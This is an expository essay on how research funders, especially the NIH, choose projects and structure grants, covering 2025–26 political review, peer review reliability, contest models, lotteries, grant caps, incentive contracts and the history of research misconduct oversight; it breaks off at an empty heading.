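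In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the NIH had unlawfully terminated hundreds of grants. In August the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the agency withhold the money, about $783 million, while the case went on. The majority thought claims for grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A different 5–4 majority left in place the ruling against the internal guidance behind the cuts. That December, the NIH agreed in a settlement to reconsider applications it had stalled or rejected under the guidance, though it did not promise to fund them. Scientists had won part of the legal argument but had no assurance of getting their grants back, and a study whose staff have left is hard to restart, even if the money comes years later.

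### Who should have the last word?

President Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, extended political control to new awards. It required each agency to have a senior political appointee review funding announcements and discretionary grants. The grants had to advance the president's priorities where applicable. Agencies could still use peer review, but only as advice, and appointees were not to defer to it routinely. The order also called for terms that would let agencies end grants "for convenience", and for commitments to "gold standard science", the subject of an earlier order.

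The administration's case was about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a review panel. The order claimed that public money had gone to ideological projects, that outsiders could not reproduce many of the results this money paid for, and that the same institutions kept winning funding. In Braun's terms, this is a charge that scientists had captured the agencies.

Scientists at the NIH had already answered part of this in June 2025, in an open letter called the Bethesda Declaration. They accused the agency's leaders of putting politics before science, and argued that stopping a $5 million study when it is 80% complete wastes $4 million rather than saving $1 million. But the $4 million is spent either way, so the question is whether finishing the study is worth the last $1 million. For most studies it probably is, since the results come at the end. An official who thinks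 the topic is worthless will disagree, but that is a reason not to start the study, and only a weak reason to stop it near the end.

The accountability argument is stronger for new awards, because elected governments have always set priorities for research. But Congress is also a principal. It votes the money and requires the NIH to use scientific peer review. Political appointees also have the same trouble judging proposals that led governments to create the agencies. The more freely appointees overrule the experts, the less the government gains from the agency's knowledge, and scientists may become less willing to supply it. In November 2025 the NIH told its institutes to stop relying on cutoff scores from peer review and to weigh the reviews together with the agency's priorities and the geographic spread of its funding.

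## How can a funder choose projects it cannot judge?

Most funders of basic research deal with adverse selection through peer review of proposals. If a proposal is to block an enzyme in tumor cells, for example, a cancer biologist who has worked on similar enzymes has a fair chance of knowing whether the plan is promising or hopeless.

A funder that relies on expert reviewers hands much of the choice to the applicants' own community. Reviewers compete for the same money, and they have friends, rivals and favorite theories. Reviewers who work further from the applicants' area would have less at stake but would also know less. Danielle Li found in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A funder that excluded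 everyone with a stake might therefore choose worse projects.

### From application to award at the NIH

The NIH runs peer review on a large scale. Jacobson (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, reports that the 2025 government shutdown forced the NIH to cancel 379 review meetings involving more than 15,000 reviewers and 27,000 applications.

Suppose a biologist wants money to study how a virus enters cells. The biologist's university submits the application, because the NIH makes grants to institutions. The application goes to the Center for Scientific Review, which has run the first stage of review for the whole agency since 2025. Before that, the NIH had 24 separate review offices (Reed 2026).

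The center assigns the application to a panel of scientists, and at least three of them write critiques. They consider the importance of the research, its rigor and feasibility, and the team's expertise and resources, according to *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, a guide by the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED. Each also gives a preliminary score on a nine-point scale. NINDS's *Scoring and Summary Statements* defines a score of 1 as exceptional.

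The panel then meets and discusses some of the applications, normally about half. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels will discuss only 30–35% in the round that ends in January 2027, because the agency had more than 35,000 applications under review even before the small-business deadlines. The panel votes the rest into a middle third, which the NIH will still consider for funding, and a bottom third, which it calls "not competitive". After each discussion, every voting member gives a score, and the NIH averages the scores.

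An advisory council of scientists and public representatives conducts a second level of review. Program staff at the relevant institute then draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director decides which applications to fund. About half of the institutes used to set a cutoff score and fund most applications that met it, according to NIH (2025). Since the January 2026 round, they have no longer relied on cutoffs, and directors also consider the applicant's career stage and existing NIH funding.

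Political appointees may also have a say in which projects are funded. In May 2026, the White House budget office and 41 other agencies proposed adding the appointee review from the president's 2025 order to the general regulations for federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Congress has blocked the rule through December 11, 2026, according to *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), a report by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the rule.

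The biologist's chances of winning a grant are poor. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger on biomedical research, puts the NIH success rate at about 13% in fiscal 2025, down from about 20% in recent years. Much of the drop came from an accounting change under which the NIH pays for several years of a grant out of a single year's budget.

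### Do reviewers agree with each other?

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, closely imitated the NIH process by having 43 reviewers critique and score 25 real applications. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how many strengths and weaknesses a given score represented. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what the applicant proposed.

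The 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' study were all strong enough to have won NIH funding, some only after revision. Reviewers might agree about which proposals are hopeless and still disagree about how to rank the good ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee tested this in *When zero may not be zero* (2021), using scores for the full range of proposals at the NIH and at another review organization. Their estimates of reliability were above 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. When they kept only the best proposals, the estimate often fell to zero. So Pier and colleagues probably found that reviewers cannot rank strong applications, rather than that they cannot review at all. But when only 13% of applications are funded, reviewers' main task is to rank the strong ones.

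*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) used panel members' scores for 2,705 Australian proposals to simulate how funding decisions would have changed with ordinary variation in those scores. About 9% of the proposals always won funding, 61% never did, and the other 29% won it in only some of the simulations.

### Do scores predict results?

Reviewers could agree and all be wrong, or they could disagree because each notices different things, in which case their average might still be useful. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) therefore compared reviewers' scores with what the grants produced. They linked more than 130,000 R01 grants (the NIH's standard grant for a research project) funded between 1980 and 2008 to the publications, citations and patents that followed. Among these funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was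 associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relationship held after they adjusted for the applicant's past publications, past grants and institution, so the panels were doing more than recognizing famous names.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed these data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They kept only the 102,740 grants that had ranked in the top 20%, because many of the older grants had won with scores too weak to be funded now. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which grants would be productive.

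The two results are compatible because a researcher with data on 100,000 grants can detect a weak average relationship that is nearly useless for choosing between two applications. If the correlation between score and outcome were 0.1, for example, the grant with the better score would have the better outcome only about 53% of the time.

Both studies looked only at funded projects, which makes scores seem less informative than they are. Suppose scores and later results have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If the funder accepts only the top 15%, the correlation among funded projects is about 0.25, because their scores are all similar. Exceptions make the problem worse, because staff who fund an application with a mediocre score usually have a reason, such as an unusual idea they think the panel missed. If they are often right, the funded projects with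 mediocre scores will do nearly as well as those with good scores.

A funder also cannot simply add the rejected projects to the comparison, because many never happen, and those that do have less money, so they would probably produce fewer papers even if the ideas were just as good. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what the funder wants. Judged by citations, Brock's description of a hot-spring microbe would have looked unremarkable for years. The evidence supports using reviewers to remove weak proposals much more than it supports using them to separate the top 10% from the next 10%.

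### What does the competition cost?

Writing proposals takes time that scientists could spend on research. A survey of top American universities found that faculty spent about 8% of their working time on proposals, or 19% of the time they had for research. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite this survey and use the economic theory of contests to examine how much of a funding program's benefit is lost to proposal writing.

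In the model, each scientist has an idea with scientific value v, which the funder cannot see, and chooses how strong a proposal to write. Scientists give up research to write proposals, and stronger proposals require giving up more. For any given strength, a good idea takes less research time to write up than a poor one, so the funder can learn something from proposals. Because writing sharpens ideas, the scientist recovers a share k of what was given up, and the rest is waste. The funder ranks the proposals and funds as many as it can afford. The share of proposals funded is the payline, p.

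Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with ideas whose value v ranges from 0.25 to 1. Poor ideas are more common than good ones, and the share worth less than v is F(v) = 1 − (16/9)(1 − v)². A proposal of strength x costs x²/v, and k is one third. These numbers do not come from data, so the results show what can happen rather than estimate what does.

The calculation is simplest when reviewers rank proposals perfectly. The funder then supports every idea above some threshold v\*, and the share of ideas above the threshold must equal the payline. This gives (16/9)(1 − v\*)² = p, or v\* = 1 − ¾√p. At a 15% payline, v\* is about 0.71.

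Winning proposals must be strong enough to deter a scientist whose idea is just below the threshold. That scientist will give up only when the effort wasted on matching the winners would be worth as much as the grant, so (1 − k)x²/v\* = v\*. All winners write proposals of this same strength, and a winner with an idea worth v wastes v\*²/v. At a 15% payline, the scientist with the best possible idea wastes about 0.50 to win a grant worth 1. The scientist at the threshold wastes 0.71 to win a grant worth 0.71, and so gains nothing.

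Averaging over all the winners gives these figures per grant:

| Payline | Value of funded research | Waste | Waste with a private reward of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Cutting the share of proposals funded from 45% to 15% improves the funded research, but waste rises faster, so the net gain per grant falls from 0.28 to 0.18. In the extreme case of a single grant and many applicants, the waste would equal the value of the funded research.

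The last column adds a private reward for winning, such as a promotion or prestige, which motivates the scientist but does nothing for science. Scientists then work harder on their proposals, but the same people win. If the program funds 15% of proposals, the wasted effort outweighs the value of the research, so science would be better off without the program.

Making proposals easier to write doesn't reduce the waste in this example. Suppose the cost of every proposal halves, to x²/(2v). The scientist just below the threshold is still willing to give up as much as the grant is worth, so the winners have to write proposals that cost as much as before to stay ahead. Proposals become about 41% stronger, and the waste stays at 0.63. AI writing tools would also leave the waste unchanged if they cut costs by the same proportion for everyone.

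Gross and Bergstrom mention two cases that fit this prediction, though they call them anecdotes. In 2012 two divisions of the NSF moved from a single full proposal to a two-stage process, partly to reduce the workload. The total workload hardly changed, and the divisions later abandoned the scheme. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications than before.

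Real reviewers are imperfect, which reduces some of the waste. If panels cannot tell a very good proposal from an excellent one, scientists have less reason to keep polishing. The model also leaves out the resources spent on reviewing and assumes that scientists cannot revise and resubmit rejected proposals. Its numbers therefore deserve little weight. Its more robust conclusions are that a low success rate makes competition wasteful and that shorter application forms may not help.

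### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. If 45% of proposals qualify and 15% win, each qualifying scientist has a one-in-three chance of a grant, so it makes sense to put only a third as much effort into a proposal as in a competition that funds the top 45%. But there are three times as many proposals per grant, so Gross and Bergstrom find that the waste per grant is the same as in that competition.

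With 100 applicants and 15 grants, their baseline gives these totals:

| | Value of funded research | Waste | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 12.1 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Lottery among the best 45 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Draw among all 100, without proposals | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The last row follows from the same assumptions and is a reason to doubt them. Gross and Bergstrom keep the pool of ideas fixed, but a draw that required no proposal would attract people with no serious idea, which is adverse selection again. If 200 people with worthless ideas joined, the net gain from the open draw would fall to 2.5, slightly below the competition. A partial lottery keeps most such people out by requiring a reasonable proposal.

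The best idea in the example is also worth only four times as much as the worst. If a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, a lottery that misses them could lose far more. Reviewers can prevent that loss only if they can recognize such ideas, and the evidence on how well they rank strong proposals is discouraging.

Several funders have tried partial lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for the New Zealand council's Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted one for other types of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. This is evidence against the contest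 model, which predicts that applicants put in less effort under a lottery, but it relies on applicants' recollections and the scheme was small.

A lottery would also give the funder a better test of its reviewers. If the NIH drew winners at random from the top 30% of applications, it could compare the results of grants ranked 5th and 25th without worrying that staff had chosen the lower-ranked ones for special reasons.

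The NIH has proposed a system that, like a lottery, would not use final scores to choose between applications in the same broad category. Under its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), panels would still score applications, but the agency would report only whether each was "most competitive" (the top quarter), "competitive" (the next quarter) or "not discussed". Even the institute's director would not see the final overall score. One reason the NIH gives is that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability".

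The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that this would make peer review less of a basis for decisions and more of an "eligibility screen", and would make it harder to see when officials had departed from the reviewers' judgment. The society accepts that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications, but argues that they can still distinguish the top of a group from the bottom. Research on reliability partly supports the NIH, because the ranking within the top quarter is probably mostly noise. But the NIH would let staff choose within each category rather than hold a lottery, which cannot favor anyone and which no applicant can influence. If staff choose, applicants have a reason to shift effort from polishing their applications to matching the agency's priorities.

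### Funding people

A funder can also judge scientists by what they have already done. Gross and Bergstrom favor this approach because scientists would then compete by doing research, which is useful even if they don't win funding. A record of good work is also harder to fake than a good plan. Some funders that choose scientists this way also give longer, more flexible grants.

A scientist's track record reflects luck and past funding as well as ability. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared early-career applicants to a Dutch program who had just won a grant with those who had just missed one, whose review scores were almost the same. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. A funder that treats such a record as evidence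 of ability will keep rewarding early luck.

Judging people may also make more room for bias. *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman and colleagues, 2019) reports a natural experiment covering 23,918 applications to Canada's health research agency, which had split its funding into one program that focused on the scientist and another that focused on the proposed research. In the agency's older programs, men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's, after adjustment for age and field. The gap was 4.0 points in the program that focused on the scientist, with no such increase in the program that focused on the research.

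Neither study rules out funding people based on their records, since judging proposals has biases too. But newcomers have no record to judge, so a funder would need a separate way to pay for their first few years of work.

### Capping awards per scientist

A funder that can't tell which of two good scientists deserves a grant can still limit how many grants each of them holds. In June 2026 the NIH proposed to limit the number of research project grants that one scientist could lead at once to two, three or four. NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) cites studies that found diminishing returns as a scientist's funding grows, and suggests that scientists may be unable to oversee very large teams.

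| Cap | Money freed | Share of research project funds | Grants for other scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.28 billion | 4.8% | 1,900 |
| 3 | $2.04 billion | 7.7% | 3,020 |
| 2 | $3.53 billion | 13.3% | 5,230 |

Few scientists would lose grants. In fiscal 2025, 10.7% of lead investigators had three or more, and only 1.2% had five or more.

To justify a cap, the NIH needs to know both that returns diminish within a laboratory and that the scientist who gets the money instead would do more with it than the large laboratory would have done with its fourth grant. The weakness of peer review supports the cap, because if panels can barely distinguish the applications that just win from those that just miss, the replacement project is probably about as good, and the money goes to a scientist who has less funding.

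However, a cap would do little to reduce the burden of competition, because it moves grants from some scientists to others without creating more grants. With a cap of three, the success rate for scientists below the cap might rise from about 13% to 14% if they submitted the same number of applications as before.

In 2017 the NIH proposed a grant cap based on a points system called the Grant Support Index, then dropped it after heavy criticism. Kwon reports in *Proposed NIH Grant Cap Criticized* that the agency instead set up a fund for early- and mid-career scientists.

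The new proposal also divided scientists. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports nearly 3,300 responses. About 40% opposed the cap, 32% were mixed and 27% supported it. The respondents chose to write in, so they are not a representative sample of scientists. Cobb (2026) reports that FASEB, a federation of biology societies, recommended a cap of three. The Association of American Cancer Institutes shared the aim of helping early-career scientists but urged NIH to consider unintended consequences.

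About 750 responses asked the NIH to consider limiting dollars instead of the number of grants. This seems sensible, since one large grant can be worth several small ones. A limit on the number of grants would encourage scientists to combine their projects into fewer, larger applications. People on both sides also warned that a scientist over the limit could put a colleague's name on a grant and keep running the project. The NIH would find this hard to detect because it can count the names on its awards more easily than it can see who directs the work.

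## How can a funder get effort, risk-taking and honest reports from funded scientists?

A funder still faces moral hazard after choosing a good project. It wants scientists to work hard, take risks and report honestly, but the rewards that encourage hard work can discourage risk-taking and honesty.

### Hidden effort and hidden risk

In Gross and Bergstrom's model of risk-taking, a scientist chooses how much effort e to put into a study and how much risk r to take, each from 0 to 1. Effort is a burden to the scientist, but risk is not. The people who hand out rewards see only the value v of the result, which is zero if the study yields nothing publishable. The reward w(v) can therefore depend only on v, and total rewards must fit a budget that grows with scientific output. Rewards include jobs and prestige as well as money.

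Close colleagues can see who works hard, but careers depend on the wider scientific community, which mostly sees a list of publications. The model doesn't cover huge projects such as those in particle physics, where effort is plainly visible.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a study produces a publication with probability e(1 − r), where e is the scientist's effort and r is the study's risk. Published results are worth r on average, so riskier studies are worth more when they work. Expected output is er(1 − r), which is highest, at 0.25, when e = 1 and r = 0.5. A reward of w gives the scientist utility √w, so scientists prefer a certain reward to a gamble with the same average. Effort reduces their utility by 0.1e². The budget equals expected output.

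If the community could see effort and risk, it could require e = 1 and r = 0.5 and pay all scientists 0.25 whether or not their study succeeded. A failed study would then reflect only bad luck. Each scientist's payoff would be √0.25 − 0.1, or 0.4.

When effort is hidden, flat pay gives the scientist no reason to work, so the community has to pay more for a publication than for a failure. If it pays the same bonus for every publication and nothing for a failure, the scientist chooses r = 0, which makes publication most likely, and publishes work worth nothing. To make risk attractive again, the community has to pay more for better results. If rewards are proportional to value (w = v), the scientist maximizes (1 − r)√r by choosing r = 1/3, and output is only 0.22. The scientist chooses r = 0.5 only if rewards rise faster than value, and that leaves very little for people whose projects fail.

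An outside planner who cared mainly about output would accept this. A community that sets its own rewards prefers something gentler:

| | Risk | Effort | Output | Scientist's payoff | Reward for a failure | Reward for a result worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and risk visible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planner | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 3.10 |
| Community | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 1.58 |

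Gross and Bergstrom give the output figures and the payoff of 0.40, and the other entries follow from their assumptions. The community produces about 19% less than it could, but its members are better off than they would be under the planner.

Gross and Bergstrom prove that the community always settles for too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. When effort also improves the published results, they give an example with the same outcome but no general proof. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single study, whereas real scientists can mix safe projects with risky ones and often salvage something from a failure.

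A government funder is somewhere between the planner and the community. It controls the money but has to ask scientists which results are valuable, so its decisions largely reflect their judgment. Funders also ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, even in programs meant for risky research. This helps them judge the applicant, but it penalizes failure.

If effort were visible and only risk were hidden, the community could still pay everyone the same without discouraging risk-taking. So a funder worried about overly cautious research may gain more from knowing whether scientists are working than from measuring how risky their projects are. Risk is also hard to recognize. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, give the example of James Allison, who kept working on one immune molecule while most clinicians doubted that immunotherapy could treat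 cancer. This was probably the risky choice, even though continuing an old line of work usually looks cautious. His work led to a new class of cancer drugs and a Nobel Prize.

### The incentive to overstate

Rewards for results also affect what scientists report. *Contracting for Research* (Häfner and Taylor, 2018) models a funder that pays a scientist to investigate a project before deciding how much to invest in it. The scientist could take the money and guess, so the funder offers a bonus if the project's outcome later agrees with the report. This bonus solves the effort problem but creates a new one.

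Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health agency pays a scientist a bonus of 10 if the scientist reports that a drug is promising and a trial then succeeds. If the scientist reports a weak finding, the agency runs a small trial with a 30% chance of success. If the scientist reports a strong finding, the agency runs a large trial, which has a 50% chance of success even if the finding was really weak. A scientist with a weak finding therefore earns an average bonus of 3 by reporting it honestly and 5 by exaggerating it.

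The agency can remove the temptation to exaggerate by paying a fixed 2 to anyone who reports a weak finding. In Häfner and Taylor's best contract, this fixed payment is largest for the weakest findings and falls to zero for the strongest. The funder also commits to treating all very strong findings alike. If the agency never ran its largest trials and exaggeration could raise the chance of success only to 45%, the fixed payment could fall to 1.5. The agency would then make less use of some excellent findings but spend less on keeping scientists honest.

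Häfner and Taylor conclude that funders should reward convincing negative results as well as positive ones, and that scientists with weak results should still receive baseline support. They are wary of proposals to tighten the usual threshold for statistical significance from 5% to 0.5%, because a stricter threshold makes exaggeration more tempting even though it makes spurious results harder to produce.

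The solution is fragile, because the contract leaves the scientist indifferent between reporting the true strength of a finding and exaggerating it. Any outside reward for a striking result, such as a paper in a prestigious journal, would make exaggeration the better choice. The bonus also requires a later outcome that tests the report. A drug trial provides one within a few years, but much basic research is never tested this way.

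### Progress reports

A funder can ask for reports during the project and adjust the scientist's pay as news comes in. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, shows that these adjustments may not benefit the funder.

In Li's model, a project is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. Work may produce a success, which everyone can see. It may also produce an interim finding, such as a promising microscope reading, that proves the project is good but that only the scientist sees. In Li's example, three projects in four are good, and work costs the scientist 1 per period. Each period of work has a 50% chance of success on a good project and a 10% chance on a bad one.

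If the funder could see the finding too, it would offer a success bonus of 3.68 for three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as a finding arrived. A scientist who knows that the project is good will work for a bonus of 2, because a 50% chance of winning it covers the cost of working, which is 1. After two periods of work with no news, a scientist is more pessimistic and sees only a 27% chance of success in the next period, so the bonus has to be 1/0.27, or about 3.68.

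When only the scientist sees the finding, this contract penalizes reporting it. Reporting cuts the bonus from 3.68 to 2, which leaves the scientist with no expected profit. A scientist who keeps quiet expects a profit of 0.84 (0.5 × 3.68 − 1) in each remaining period at the higher bonus.

Li finds that the funder can do no better than to ignore reports and announce the bonuses in advance. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods and 2 after that. After the third period, only a scientist who has a finding will think it worth continuing. The same schedule is best even if the finding comes with evidence that nobody could fake, because the scientist can still hide it.

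Li compares this with the NIH, which requires annual progress reports and uses them to decide whether to continue funding, but generally sets the amount for each year when it makes the award. The two are only partly alike, because the NIH pays for costs rather than for success. Also, a scientist without a finding chooses to stop in Li's model, while a real scientist whose staff depend on the grant would rather carry on, and so has a reason to write a hopeful report. Li's result therefore supports fixing payments in advance, but it doesn't show that progress reports are a reliable guide to which projects should continue.

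### Paying for the method

The funder can also pay for an agreed study regardless of what it finds. If the milestone for payment is recruiting 400 patients rather than getting a promising result, the scientist earns nothing extra from the funder by exaggerating the result. But the scientist still knows more than the funder about what the study costs.

*Contracting for Information* (Wang 2026) examines this problem when a researcher can also make a hidden investment, for example in equipment or training, that makes low costs more likely. The funder offers a menu of experiments, each with a payment. The researcher decides whether to invest, learns how expensive the work will be, and then chooses from the menu.

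In another invented example, a thorough study costs an efficient researcher 10 and an inefficient one 20. If the funder pays 20 for it, an efficient researcher can claim to be inefficient and keep 10. If the funder asks inefficient researchers for a smaller study and pays their cost of 12, an efficient researcher, who could do that study for 6, gains only 6 by pretending. The funder can then pay efficient researchers less for the thorough study, but it learns less from the inefficient ones.

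The smaller study also weakens the incentive to invest. If new equipment raises a researcher's chance of being efficient by 30 percentage points, it is worth 3 to the researcher when efficiency brings an extra 10, but only 1.8 when it brings an extra 6. Wang finds that the funder may induce too little investment but never too much when there are two possible cost levels, and may induce either when there are three. A funder that leaves researchers no surplus from their grants may therefore cause laboratories to stop preparing for the next grant.

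Wang assumes that the funder can verify which experiment the researcher ran, and treats the paper's results as an upper bound on what a funder with less information could achieve. The assumption is reasonable for a clinical trial, where inspectors can count patients. It is much less reasonable for exploratory work, because the scientist often chooses the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one. Milestones based on methods are therefore most useful when the funder already knows what it wants done.

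### Longer grants

Time can ease the conflict between effort and risk. A patient funder can forgive early failures and still deter idleness later, because a long run of failures is stronger evidence of idleness than a single one. In the earlier example of risky projects, one failure left only a 14% chance that the scientist had done no work. After five failures in a row the chance would be about 40%, and after ten about 80%.

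Some good projects need this patience. James Rothman, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2013, recalled "five years of failure" before the first sign of success, and doubted that young scientists could still get such support, as Franzoni and Stephan recount. In a model by the economist Gustavo Manso, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-run success and give timely feedback.

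In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this idea by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appointed investigators for five years and typically renewed them at least once. It chose "people, not projects", so investigators could drop an idea that wasn't working. The first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointment received funding for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure.

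Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI scientists with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, because HHMI picks outstanding scientists and a comparison with the average NIH grantee would be misleading. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records suggested they were plausible HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time. According to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the HHMI group was 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the researchers followed their work through 2006.

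Azoulay and colleagues estimate that appointment by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) increased the number of papers scientists published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists changed topics more and used more novel keywords. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

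The near-doubling of top papers and the change in topics are better evidence of exploration than the increase in flops. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier research, and as evidence that HHMI did not merely pick rising stars. This seems a little generous, because if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed.

The study also did not isolate the effect of patience. HHMI investigators had more money, more prestige and regular meetings with other leading scientists, and they may have attracted better students. Weighting can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that did not show up in publication records. The results come from an elite group, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if the NIH gave everyone the same terms.

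In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) studied the length and size of grants separately. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant of a random size, between $100,000 and $2 million, and a random length, between two and ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make, such as pursuing riskier projects or working faster.

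Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. This fits Gross and Bergstrom's emphasis on livelihoods, because a scientist who may lose their job in three years gains little from a seven-year grant. Longer grants also made professors less concerned with speed, whether or not they had tenure. Larger grants encouraged them to expand existing projects rather than pursue new directions. But changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the probability that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

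The professors also did not value extra time very highly. On average they would give up only about $50,000 for another year, on grants that averaged nearly $800,000. In 2015 the NIH introduced an award that made a similar trade. By Myers and Tham's estimate, it lasted about 30% longer than the agency's usual grants and paid 10–20% less in total. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared having to lay off staff.

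These answers are about hypothetical money, and only about 3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, though those who did resembled the rest in funding and publications. The survey doesn't contradict the HHMI study, because the survey changed the terms of one grant and nothing else about a scientist's career, while HHMI also changed how it handled renewal. Together, the two studies suggest that a funder that only adds a year or two to its grants should not expect much bolder research.

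### Curiosity and reputation

An objection to all these models is that scientists don't work mainly for money. Many could earn more elsewhere, and they care about the problems they study and what their peers think of them. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Azoulay and colleagues recount that the reviewers liked two of them and advised dropping the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into the third anyway, knowing that failure would end the funding. The project worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize for the research.

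Contract theory would not have predicted this gamble, although the case, like Brock's, is famous partly because it succeeded. Psychologists also worry that pay for performance leads people to repeat what has worked before. If curiosity already makes scientists work hard, a funder can get effort without punishing failure. It can pay the same whether a study succeeds or fails, which lets scientists take more risks. The objection is therefore a good argument for flexible, failure-tolerant grants, at least for scientists who have already shown that they are curious. But HHMI did not rely on curiosity alone, since its second review was much more sensitive to performance than its first.

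Curious scientists also aren't necessarily interested in what the funder wants to know, or honest about what they find. Someone who has believed in an idea for ten years may overstate the evidence for it even with no bonus for doing so.

Gross and Bergstrom already include reputation in their model by counting prestige as part of the reward. Scientists earn prestige mostly by publishing discoveries, so it encourages effort and discourages risk in the same way as money, and a funder cannot remove it by paying a flat salary. The survey suggests that this incentive also limits how much grants can improve reliability. Only 17% of professors chose greater accuracy as one of their two changes, and neither a longer nor a larger grant had any clear effect on that choice. Myers and Tham conclude that scientists neglect accuracy because it brings too little reward, not because they lack money or time.

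## How does the United States police research misconduct?

Better grants do little to make scientists more accurate, so funders also punish the worst dishonesty. In American biomedical research, universities investigate their own staff. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a small part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), then reviews how they conducted the investigations. The government also ran its own investigations for about ten years, but largely stopped because they went badly.

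### Ten years of federal investigators

Representative Al Gore chaired the first congressional hearing on research misconduct in 1981, after cases came to light at four major research centers. The Office of Research Integrity's own history, *The Beginning*, counts only about twelve disclosed cases between 1974 and 1981. More cases followed, along with reports that universities and the NIH were handling them poorly. A 1985 law required institutions to set up procedures for dealing with allegations. In 1989, after inquiries by Representative John Dingell, the NIH created an Office of Scientific Integrity, whose staff investigated scientists directly.

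The best-known case handled by the NIH's Office of Scientific Integrity concerned Thereza Imanishi-Kari, who had published a disputed 1986 paper with the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. In 1991 the office accused her of falsifying data and recommended a ten-year ban on federal grants. By then the office had many critics. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) recounts that critics compared its investigators to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent film, and that the NIH's own director told Congress of doubts about its fairness. In 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with the Office of Research Integrity and gave accused scientists a hearing before an appeals panel, where their lawyers could cross-examine witnesses.

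ORI upheld the charges, but in June 1996 the panel cleared Imanishi-Kari of all 19 counts, according to MIT News. The panel had overturned findings in two other prominent cases in 1993. It required ORI to prove that a scientist had intentionally broken standards in force at the time.

HHS then reviewed the whole system. In October 1999 it moved any federal fact-finding from ORI to its inspector general, who investigates fraud and waste in the department's programs. ORI continued to review what universities had done. The department said the change would improve its procedures, though the defeats had probably weakened ORI's position too. The government stopped investigating routinely, but HHS still has the legal power to open an investigation at any time.

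### What counts as misconduct

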